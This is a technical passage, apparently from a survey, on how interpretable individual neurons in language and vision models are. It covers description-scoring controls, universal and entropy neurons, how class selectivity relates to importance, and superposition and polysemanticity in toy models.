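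The features did differ in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues also measured. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. They conclude that a high average score can't establish that sparse autoencoders found learned features, not that the autoencoders fail to find them. They tested autoencoder features rather than neurons, so their results don't show how a random transformer's neurons would score. But neurons are scored the same way, so the same objection applies to describing a neuron as "fires on the word *blue*".

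### Scores that don't depend on the description

The way test items are assembled can also produce a high score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) re-examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL release. For each neuron, the files list the top-activating passages first, then the random ones. Chen scored a rule that uses neither the description nor the text and predicts activity throughout the first five passages and none in the rest. The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, which used the description.

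Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. The problem is still real, because a simulator's score improves if it recognises which passages are active, even if it can't identify which token matters. One way to avoid this is to score only on random passages, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) does as a check. But a rarely active unit will hardly ever fire in random passages, so this method probably understates how good its description is.

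A simpler control is to shuffle the descriptions, so that each unit is scored with another unit's description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also uses shuffling as a baseline. Chen tried it on autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, with passages cut from ordinary text at random points. An open simulator with 8 billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So the descriptions carried information, but they left most of the activity unexplained.

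### An index of several meanings

The claim that a neuron has several meanings needs the same care, because a clustering algorithm will sort any 50 images into groups. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to measure whether the groups are better than chance would produce.

They take the 50 image patches that activate a channel of ResNet-50 most, turn each into a vector with CLIP (a model that places images and texts in one space), and sort the vectors into two to five clusters. They then collect three kinds of evidence:

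- Separation, $S$: how much closer each patch is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. If the average distances are 0.2 and 0.5, the patch scores $(0.5 - 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6$.
- Agreement with labels, $Q$: how well the clusters match the classes of the images that the patches came from.
- Nameability, $D$: how much better each cluster matches its best text description than its second best.

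Each raw score is converted to its distance, in standard deviations, from the average of 20 scores from randomised data. A function then maps chance level to 0.5 and very high values to nearly 1. The index is the product of the three results, $\hat S \hat Q \hat D$, so a neuron at chance on all three gets 0.125, and a high value requires all three kinds of evidence.

The randomisation shuffles the cluster labels for $Q$, which is a sound null, but rotates all the vectors together for separation, $S$. Separation depends only on the distances between vectors, which rotation doesn't change, so the randomised data should score exactly the same as the real data. It is therefore unclear why separation alone distinguished real neurons from the null perfectly in the network's last stage (an AUROC of 1.000). For the full index in that stage, the paper's table gives an AUROC of 0.987, but its text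 gives 0.599.

The index also depends heavily on its settings. When 40 patches were used instead of 50, the ranking of neurons correlated only 0.42 with the original ranking. When the text model was changed, the nameability scores correlated only 0.21 with the original scores.

Gupta and Kumar tested ten high-scoring neurons by editing images. When they replaced the patch that excited the neuron most with another patch from the same cluster, the activation rose by 0.15 relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered the activation, as did a patch chosen for an unrelated neuron. The drop with the other cluster is puzzling because its patches are also among the neuron's top 50. Perhaps the rest of the image has to match. The edits changed the input, not the neuron, so they don't test the neuron against the control standard.

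### A machine score that follows human ratings

The tests above use a description or a cluster as a stand-in for human understanding. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, instead predict how well people would do on a task. A person sees images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then says which of two new images activates it more. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

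The machine version replaces the person with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. For a new image $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If $q^+$ is the image that really activates the unit more and $q^-$ the other, the predicted chance of a right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}$$

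The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. Only the constant $\alpha$ is fitted to human data, from 5 percent of the rated units.

The ratings come from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which collected more than 130,000 human responses. Over 767 units, the machine score correlated 0.80 with people's success. Even a perfect predictor would have reached only 0.82, because about 30 people rated each unit and the ratings are therefore noisy. The correlation was 0.98 for averages over whole models. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict which unrated units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and tested those units on 236 new participants. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

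*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit is active and how well people understood it. This is a reason not to rely on rarity, a common shortcut, when screening vision networks for interpretable units.

With the human step removed, the team could score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Average scores ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). The team also tracked one ResNet-50 through training. Its score was well above 0.5 before training, rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, and then fell slowly while accuracy kept improving. An untrained network is therefore a fairer baseline than 0.5, probably because random filters respond to features like colour and brightness, which make their top images look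 alike.

The human task uses only images from the two extremes, and the score inherits this weakness, so a channel like the one for snow and dogs could get an excellent score.

### Readable neurons and important neurons

A neuron can pass all these tests and still matter little to the network. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied this with image classifiers, using class selectivity as the measure of how clear a neuron's preference is:

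$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while one that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

In one study, researchers deleted units one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy in three networks: a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Selective units were no more important than unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the more selective channels tended to matter less, with a rank correlation of −0.428. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers. In later layers,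 where one might most expect class detectors, there was no relation between selectivity and importance.

Deleting a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore added a term of adjustable strength to the training objective, which rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2 percent. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. Raising selectivity made every network they tried less accurate.

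Later researchers mostly accept the result for single deletions but dispute how much follows from it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed it, then deleted many units together and found signs that selectivity helps a little. Deleting a single unit probably doesn't show this because other units can do its work. The kind of selectivity also matters. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found that deleting units tuned to line orientation hurt accuracy more than deleting untuned ones.

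The stage of training may also matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs, which earlier experiments had hardly examined. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that increasing selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks (images deliberately altered to fool the classifier) but less resistant to natural distortions. Whether selectivity is harmful therefore depends partly on which of these the network needs to handle.

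Class selectivity is also a narrow kind of readability. A channel that detects wheels has an obvious meaning, but it responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so its selectivity for any one class is low. It would count as unselective in the deletion experiments. Those experiments are good evidence against inferring importance from a clear preference for one class, but they don't show how much a network depends on its wheel detectors.

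## Which neurons turn out to be interpretable, and how many are there?

When researchers check every neuron in a language model against a demanding standard, usually a few percent or fewer pass. The most recent counts come from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and about 2 million neurons, and counted the neurons that have a counterpart in a separately trained model. Larger models had more of these neurons, but they made up a smaller share of the total. The newest language models in the study are from the Qwen2.5 family (2024). Liu and colleagues studied the newer Qwen3 4B, but they measured the average quality of its neuron descriptions and did not count how many neurons pass.

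The best-documented individual neurons come from much smaller and older networks.

### Cells for quotes, line length and sentiment

The units that track quotation marks and line length appear in Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained networks to predict the next character of either *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux kernel. The networks were LSTMs, which read one character at a time and carry a list of memory cells from each character to the next. A cell's value changes by the rule

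$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

where $f_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to keep, $g_t$ is the new content and $i_t$ sets how much of it to add. Every cell has its own $f_t$ and $i_t$, so the cells form a privileged basis, much as MLP neurons do. A cell whose $f_t$ stays near 1 can hold a value for a long time, and several cells in the trained networks behaved this way.

One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the brackets after an "if", and another cell's value rose as the indentation of the code deepened. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could directly detect dependencies of at most 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells developed on short passages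 and also worked on longer ones.

The evidence for these cells is text coloured by each cell's value. The colours closely match the features the cells are said to track, but they can't show whether the network used the quotation cell to predict the closing quotation mark. The LSTMs did beat a model that saw only the last 20 characters, especially on characters that depend on distant context, so information about that context was somewhere in the network.

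Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, went further and changed the unit they had found. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. To tell positive from negative reviews, they then fitted a linear classifier to the network's final state after each review, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They inspected the classifier's weights and found a single unit that corresponded to sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

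To test whether the unit controlled sentiment, the researchers fixed it at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At 1, the network wrote lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it mostly wrote complaints. The control was imperfect, because reviews written at −1 sometimes contained praise, and one began "Great little item."

The researchers used sentiment labels to find the unit, so the search wasn't strictly hypothesis-free, but they hadn't trained the network to recognise sentiment. They had trained it only on reviews, where knowing whether the customer is happy helps predict much of the text that follows. This may explain why the unit tracked sentiment so cleanly. Sentiment is less useful for predicting general text, so a model trained on general text may be less likely to devote a single unit to it.

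### Object detectors in image networks

Something similar happens in image networks. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a convolutional network to classify scenes without object labels. Some of its units still learned to detect particular objects. Scenes consist of objects, so detecting beds, for example, helps a network recognise bedrooms.

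Later interventions confirmed that some object detectors affect the output. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier with channels for planes, heads, fur and snow. Setting a snow channel to zero cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. They also describe a network that generates pictures of churches, where setting 20 tree channels to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels. Turning on door channels added doors only where a door made sense and did nothing in the sky, so their effect depends on what the rest of the network is computing.

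Feucht and Bau report that the more interpretable channels in the scene classifier also mattered more for classification. Morcos and colleagues, however, found in deletion experiments that selective units were no more important than others. Both results can hold if importance depends on the class. Removing a snow detector lowers accuracy a lot on ski resorts and hardly at all on kitchens, so the effect on overall accuracy can be small.

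The evidence for some famous units is weaker. Feucht and Bau also cover a CLIP unit that responds to Spider-Man. The evidence for it comes from the real and synthetic images that excite it most. These suggest that the unit's activity matches the concept, but not that the unit controls the model's behavior.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

The searches above each turned up a few striking units. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, instead screened every neuron in a model by comparing training runs that differed only in the random seed. They ran five copies of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. To allow for chance matches, they also correlated it with random mixtures of each layer's neurons. The score for neuron $i$ is

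$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\, r_{i,j}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\, \bar r_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big)$$

where $r_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$ and $\bar r_{i,j}^{(m)}$ its correlation with a random mixture. They call a neuron universal if its score exceeds 0.5. Of the model's 98,304 neurons, 1,253 did.

These neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of detectors for something specific. To find out what they detected, the team inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as "the token contains a digit". A test's score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activity that disappears once we know the test's result. Suppose the test is "the token contains a comma", and a neuron's activity is 5 and 3 on two tokens with a comma and 0 on eight tokens without one. The variance over all ten tokens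 is 2.76, and the average variance within the two groups, weighted by their size, is 0.2, so the test explains 93 percent of the variance.

The universal neurons fell into a few families:

- Word neurons, the most common kind, fire on one particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. Some fire on a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have one.
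- Previous-token neurons do the same for the token before the current one, for instance when it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token says. They are concentrated in layers 0 to 2.
- Syntax neurons fire on features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Topic neurons fire in particular contexts, such as medical abstracts, text that isn't in English, or places in Canada.

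The position neurons are a little surprising, because GPT-2 already receives a vector that encodes each token's position. Gurnee and colleagues found them using a method from Voita and colleagues, which measures how much information a neuron's activation contains about position. As with the other families in the list, the evidence shows only what activates these neurons and not what effect they have.

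Gurnee and colleagues studied the neurons' effects separately, using their output weights. Past the middle of the network, many neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Near the end, neurons that lower the scores of such a set become more common. These neurons fire more often when the next token belongs to the set. Someone who looked only at when a year-suppressing neuron fires would probably conclude that it predicts years, although its direct effect is to make them less likely. The researchers suggest that promoting and suppressing neurons together give the model a better-calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next.

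Work on newer models supports using extreme values in these token lists as a sign that a neuron has a single meaning. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) studied neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that Hong and colleagues had tied to specific concepts. Ablating those neurons had made the models worse at producing knowledge about the concepts. The typical concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95 percent in OLMo.

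### Neurons that regulate confidence

One of the most unusual neurons found in GPT-2 medium is in the final layer and has very large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Training penalises large weights, so these should have shrunk if the neuron did nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the neuron's effect to the normalisation just before the final token scores. The neuron writes a long vector in a direction that the score matrix $W_U$ mostly ignores. The normalisation then divides the whole residual stream by a larger number, which shrinks every token's score. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the neuron doubles the divisor, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident.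 Entropy is the usual measure of how evenly probabilities are spread, so they call it an entropy neuron.

They tested the explanation by fixing the neuron at increasingly large values and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The divisor rose sharply and the entropy rose with it, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They also found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction, and increasing its activation made the model more confident. This is good evidence that the neurons can regulate confidence, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses them that way, because, as the team acknowledges, the neurons don't produce fixed values in ordinary operation. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

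Some neurons also shrink an attention head's output by making the head attend more to the first token of the text, from which most heads copy very little. The team confirmed this by ablating one such neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, after which the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether universal neurons matter as a group by setting all of them to zero in GPT-2 small, which changed the model's predictions substantially. Setting all the other neurons to zero reportedly changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that about 94 percent of the model's neurons barely affect its predictions, which is hard to believe and which the paper doesn't explain. The size of the contrast is also uncertain because the experiment used zeros rather than averages. Universal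 neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so much of the damage may come from losing basic information about which words are in the input.

### What share of neurons passes

| Model | Neurons searched | Standard applied | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (Bills and colleagues) | 307,200 | Simulated activity from GPT-4's description scores at least 0.8 | about 0.6% |
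| GPT-2 medium (Gurnee and colleagues) | 98,304 | Score above 0.5 for recurring across five seeds | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M (Gurnee and colleagues) | 36,864 | The same | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 small (Gurnee and colleagues) | 36,864 | The same | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 small (Nandan and colleagues) | 36,864 | Score above 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, against one other seed at a time | 11.33%, 5.71% or 2.41% |

The first share is based on Huang and colleagues' count of roughly 1,700 neurons. The figure for GPT-2 medium is calculated from a count of 1,253 neurons, although the percentage in the paper's text is 1.23.

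These numbers can't be ranked against each other, mainly because they measure different properties. The GPT-2 XL figure measures how well a sentence predicts a neuron's activity. The others measure how many neurons reappear in another training run, which doesn't require anyone to understand them. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that reappear usually have a clear interpretation, but an interpretable neuron can also appear in only one run. The numbers also depend on the threshold. Nandan and colleagues' share falls by more than half when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. Most units pass a much looser standard, such as whether their top ten sentences share a pattern, but so do most random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

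A neuron can have more than one meaning even when its description scores very high. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific parts, includes a neuron from the small model Gemma 3 270M whose description scored 0.93, although the neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

The models that write and test the descriptions also affect the result. Choi and colleagues' scores dropped when they changed only the simulator, so the number of neurons that pass a cut-off of 0.8 would depend on which simulator is used.

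Neurons are more interpretable in some layers than in others, so a sample of early layers can give a different estimate from a sample of the whole network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that summarises each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. These graphs predicted neuron activity well in early layers and gradually worse in later ones. This may be because early layers contain many neurons that respond to single words, which makes them easy to describe.

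The activation function, $g$ in the MLP formula, can matter more than any of this. In *Sparse Transformer*, keeping only the most active neurons made descriptions far more accurate. Accuracy averaged 86.6 percent over 100 neurons in the sparse model and 66.7 percent in an ordinary model of the same width, so width doesn't explain the gain. An ordinary model that predicted text equally well averaged 60.5 percent. The table omits these figures because they are average accuracies, not shares of neurons that passed. But they suggest that a low share in GPT-2 needn't hold for every transformer.

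### Do larger or better models have more readable neurons?

For image networks, the most direct evidence comes from human tests. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, some trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. When people chose which of two new images activated a unit more, they were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. The newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Zimmermann and colleagues also found lower machine scores for more accurate classifiers.

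The 80 percent figure also depends on taking the two new images from the extremes of the unit's activity. When the researchers drew them from the 99th percentile instead, people did much worse. With synthetic example images, they did little better than guessing. Units that were easy in the original test weren't reliably easy in the harder one.

The early evidence from language models was mixed. GPT-2 small has more than three times the share of universal neurons that GPT-2 medium has, which might suggest that larger models have fewer. But Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small and a share as low as GPT-2 medium's, so size alone can't explain the gap. OpenAI's finding that descriptions scored worse on larger models is also ambiguous. Feucht and Bau cite a possible explanation from an earlier study by Gurnee. A small model may have one neuron for all capital letters, while a large one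 has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting online. Each of these neurons would score poorly on a test for "capital letters", even though it is more specific than the small model's neuron.

Dravid and colleagues measured the effect of size over a much wider range. They paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and ran both on the same 10 million tokens. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart. No minimum correlation is required, so this is a looser standard than Gurnee and colleagues'. Untrained networks still produced very few matches, with no trend as they got larger. In trained networks, the number of matches followed

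$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $c$ depends on the pair of families. If a model has 50 times as many neurons, which is roughly the range they covered, it should have about 7 to 15 times as many matches. The share would fall to between a seventh and a third of its earlier value. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

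The matched neurons also became clearer as models grew, while the rest did not. In Pythia, the token lists of matched neurons had increasingly extreme values, while those of the others stayed close to a bell curve. For vision, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron showed a single feature. In larger versions of OpenCLIP, more of the matched neurons passed this test and fewer of the others did. This might help explain the flat or falling averages in the other vision studies, since a minority of neurons can improve without raising the average. However, the test used only top activations, so it would miss a second meaning at lower ones.

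Matched neurons in larger Pythia models also fired more on code and mathematics and less on general prose, although all the Pythia models had trained on the same data. Dravid and colleagues found one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B using general text, then used it to pick out JavaScript from a separate collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The team chose this neuron as a case study, so typical matched neurons may be less precise.

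## Why do most neurons have no single meaning?

Most neurons don't meet the standards used for these counts, but many still respond to things people can name. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

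There are four main explanations. The network may have more things to represent than it has neurons. Training may have put two things on one neuron by accident. The coordinates may have no special status, in which case there is no reason to expect each neuron to have a single meaning. Or the neuron may have a single meaning that people and their tests miss. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network.

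### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog's ear" or "is in Korean". A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap, which is called superposition. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so allowing a little overlap makes room for many more features.

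The idea that networks spread concepts over many units is old. Barez and colleagues trace it to work by Hinton and others in 1986. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed superposition arising during training in a network small enough to analyse in full. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ made-up features. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the features into $m$ hidden dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover them:

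$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ is a list of constants called biases, and column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. The best arrangement for equally important, equally sparse features is a triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

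$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad W_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad W_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is $\cos 120° = -0.5$. To read feature $i$ back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$ and applies the ReLU. With the biases at zero, this gives:

| Input $x$ | Hidden vector $h$ | Before the ReLU | Output $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
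| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU removes the overlap with the other two. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

If we treat the two hidden numbers as neurons, the first is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. The second is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. Each neuron responds to more than one feature, and would still do so if we rotated the triangle. A neuron is zero for a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to the neuron's axis, and at most one of the three directions can be.

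### When features begin to share dimensions

The ReLU is what makes sharing worthwhile. If only one feature is active at a time, with value 1, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the false signal that one feature produces in the readout of another. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds to the loss, and the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU keeps negative overlaps from adding to the loss and lets a negative bias cancel small positive ones.

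This only holds while one feature is active at a time, which is why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, with importance 1 and $I$, and no biases. Each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, and its value is then uniform between 0 and 1. If the network drops the second feature, its error is the feature's whole value whenever that feature is active. The average square of that value is 1/3, so the expected loss is $Ip/3$. The network can instead store the features in opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$, and recover either one perfectly when only that one is active. When both are active, its error on each is the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so the expected loss is $(1+I)\,p^2/6$.

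If the two features are equally important, dropping one gives a loss of $p/3$ and sharing the dimension gives a loss of $p^2/3$. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, sharing gives a tenth of the loss that dropping does. Biases reduce the loss from dropping somewhat, because the network can then output the missing feature's average. At $p = 0.5$, the loss is lowest if the network drops the second feature when its importance is below 1/3, shares the dimension when it is between 1/3 and 3, and gives the second feature the whole dimension when it is above 3.

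The best arrangement therefore changes abruptly, and Elhage and colleagues saw the same sharp changes when they trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances. In another experiment, they trained a network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, in a pentagon.

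The hidden numbers in these networks aren't neurons in the strict sense, because no nonlinearity acts on them. The researchers therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. They kept the best of 1,000 networks at each sparsity level. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active between 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons. The next three shared two neurons in a kind of binary code: one feature turned on the first neuron, another the second, and the third both. When features were active 5 to 8 percent of the time, every neuron was polysemantic.

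The hidden ReLU does nothing useful in that task, so they also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Again the neurons became polysemantic as the features became rarer, and at intermediate levels of rarity the same network contained both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from one feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture. The ResNet-50 channel that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs fits this pattern.

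The toy models also suggest that features are more likely to share a neuron if they rarely occur together, because they then interfere less with each other. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. The same mixture of features could therefore appear in separate training runs, so a neuron that recurs across random seeds doesn't necessarily have a single meaning.

### Shared neurons without superposition

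Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be spread over several neurons. Individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They attribute this to cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 when A is present but only 1/3 otherwise, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the probability is always 1/2, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With squared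 error, both options would have the same loss, 0.5.

That model has too few neurons for its features. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, show that features can land on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Their toy model is similar to the first one above, but only one feature is ever active at a time, there are no biases, and training penalises the absolute size of the hidden activations. If $W_i$ lists feature $i$'s weights on the $m$ neurons, the loss is

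$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \|W_i\|_1\Big]$$

where $\|W_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate, regardless of size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature has weight on only one neuron, most likely the one where its initial weight was largest.

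Two features may by chance start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the middle term pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes either feature off, and the neuron ends up with a positive weight for one feature and a negative weight for the other.

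The expected number of such neurons follows from counting pairs. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, each pair has a $1/m$ chance of starting on the same neuron, and half of those have opposite signs:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula fairly closely. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and four in a network of 4,096, which has 16 neurons per feature. The expected number falls below one only with more than about 16,000 neurons.

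A reader of the original post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. When two features with opposite weights are both active, they cancel, which would push training to separate them. The authors replied that most unrelated features very rarely occur together. The reader found this plausible but wanted to see results for different rates of co-occurrence. It is also unclear how well the mechanism carries over to real networks, which are seldom trained with this penalty. A later workshop version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. A plain ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, so it can't use opposite signs in this way, but Choi and colleagues found that the gated neurons in Llama can be strongly negative.

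The right remedy depends on the cause. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, a penalty on hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, the same kind of penalty concentrates each feature on a single neuron, which makes accidental sharing possible. Changing how training proceeds might work better against accidental sharing. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting the biases at negative values made neurons about as monosemantic as the best penalty did, without raising the loss. Lecomte and colleagues propose copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training further. If the sharing was accidental, the copies might diverge until each represents one feature.

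### Coordinates that nothing singles out

A layer can also have mixed coordinates when it has plenty of room for its features and no accident has mixed them. Suppose a layer with no privileged basis stores "noun" as (1, 0) and "plural" as (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each coordinate now responds to both features. If the weights that read the layer rotate in the same way, the network's output stays the same. Unlike in the triangle example, some rotation would make each coordinate respond to only one feature, but training doesn't favor that rotation over the others.

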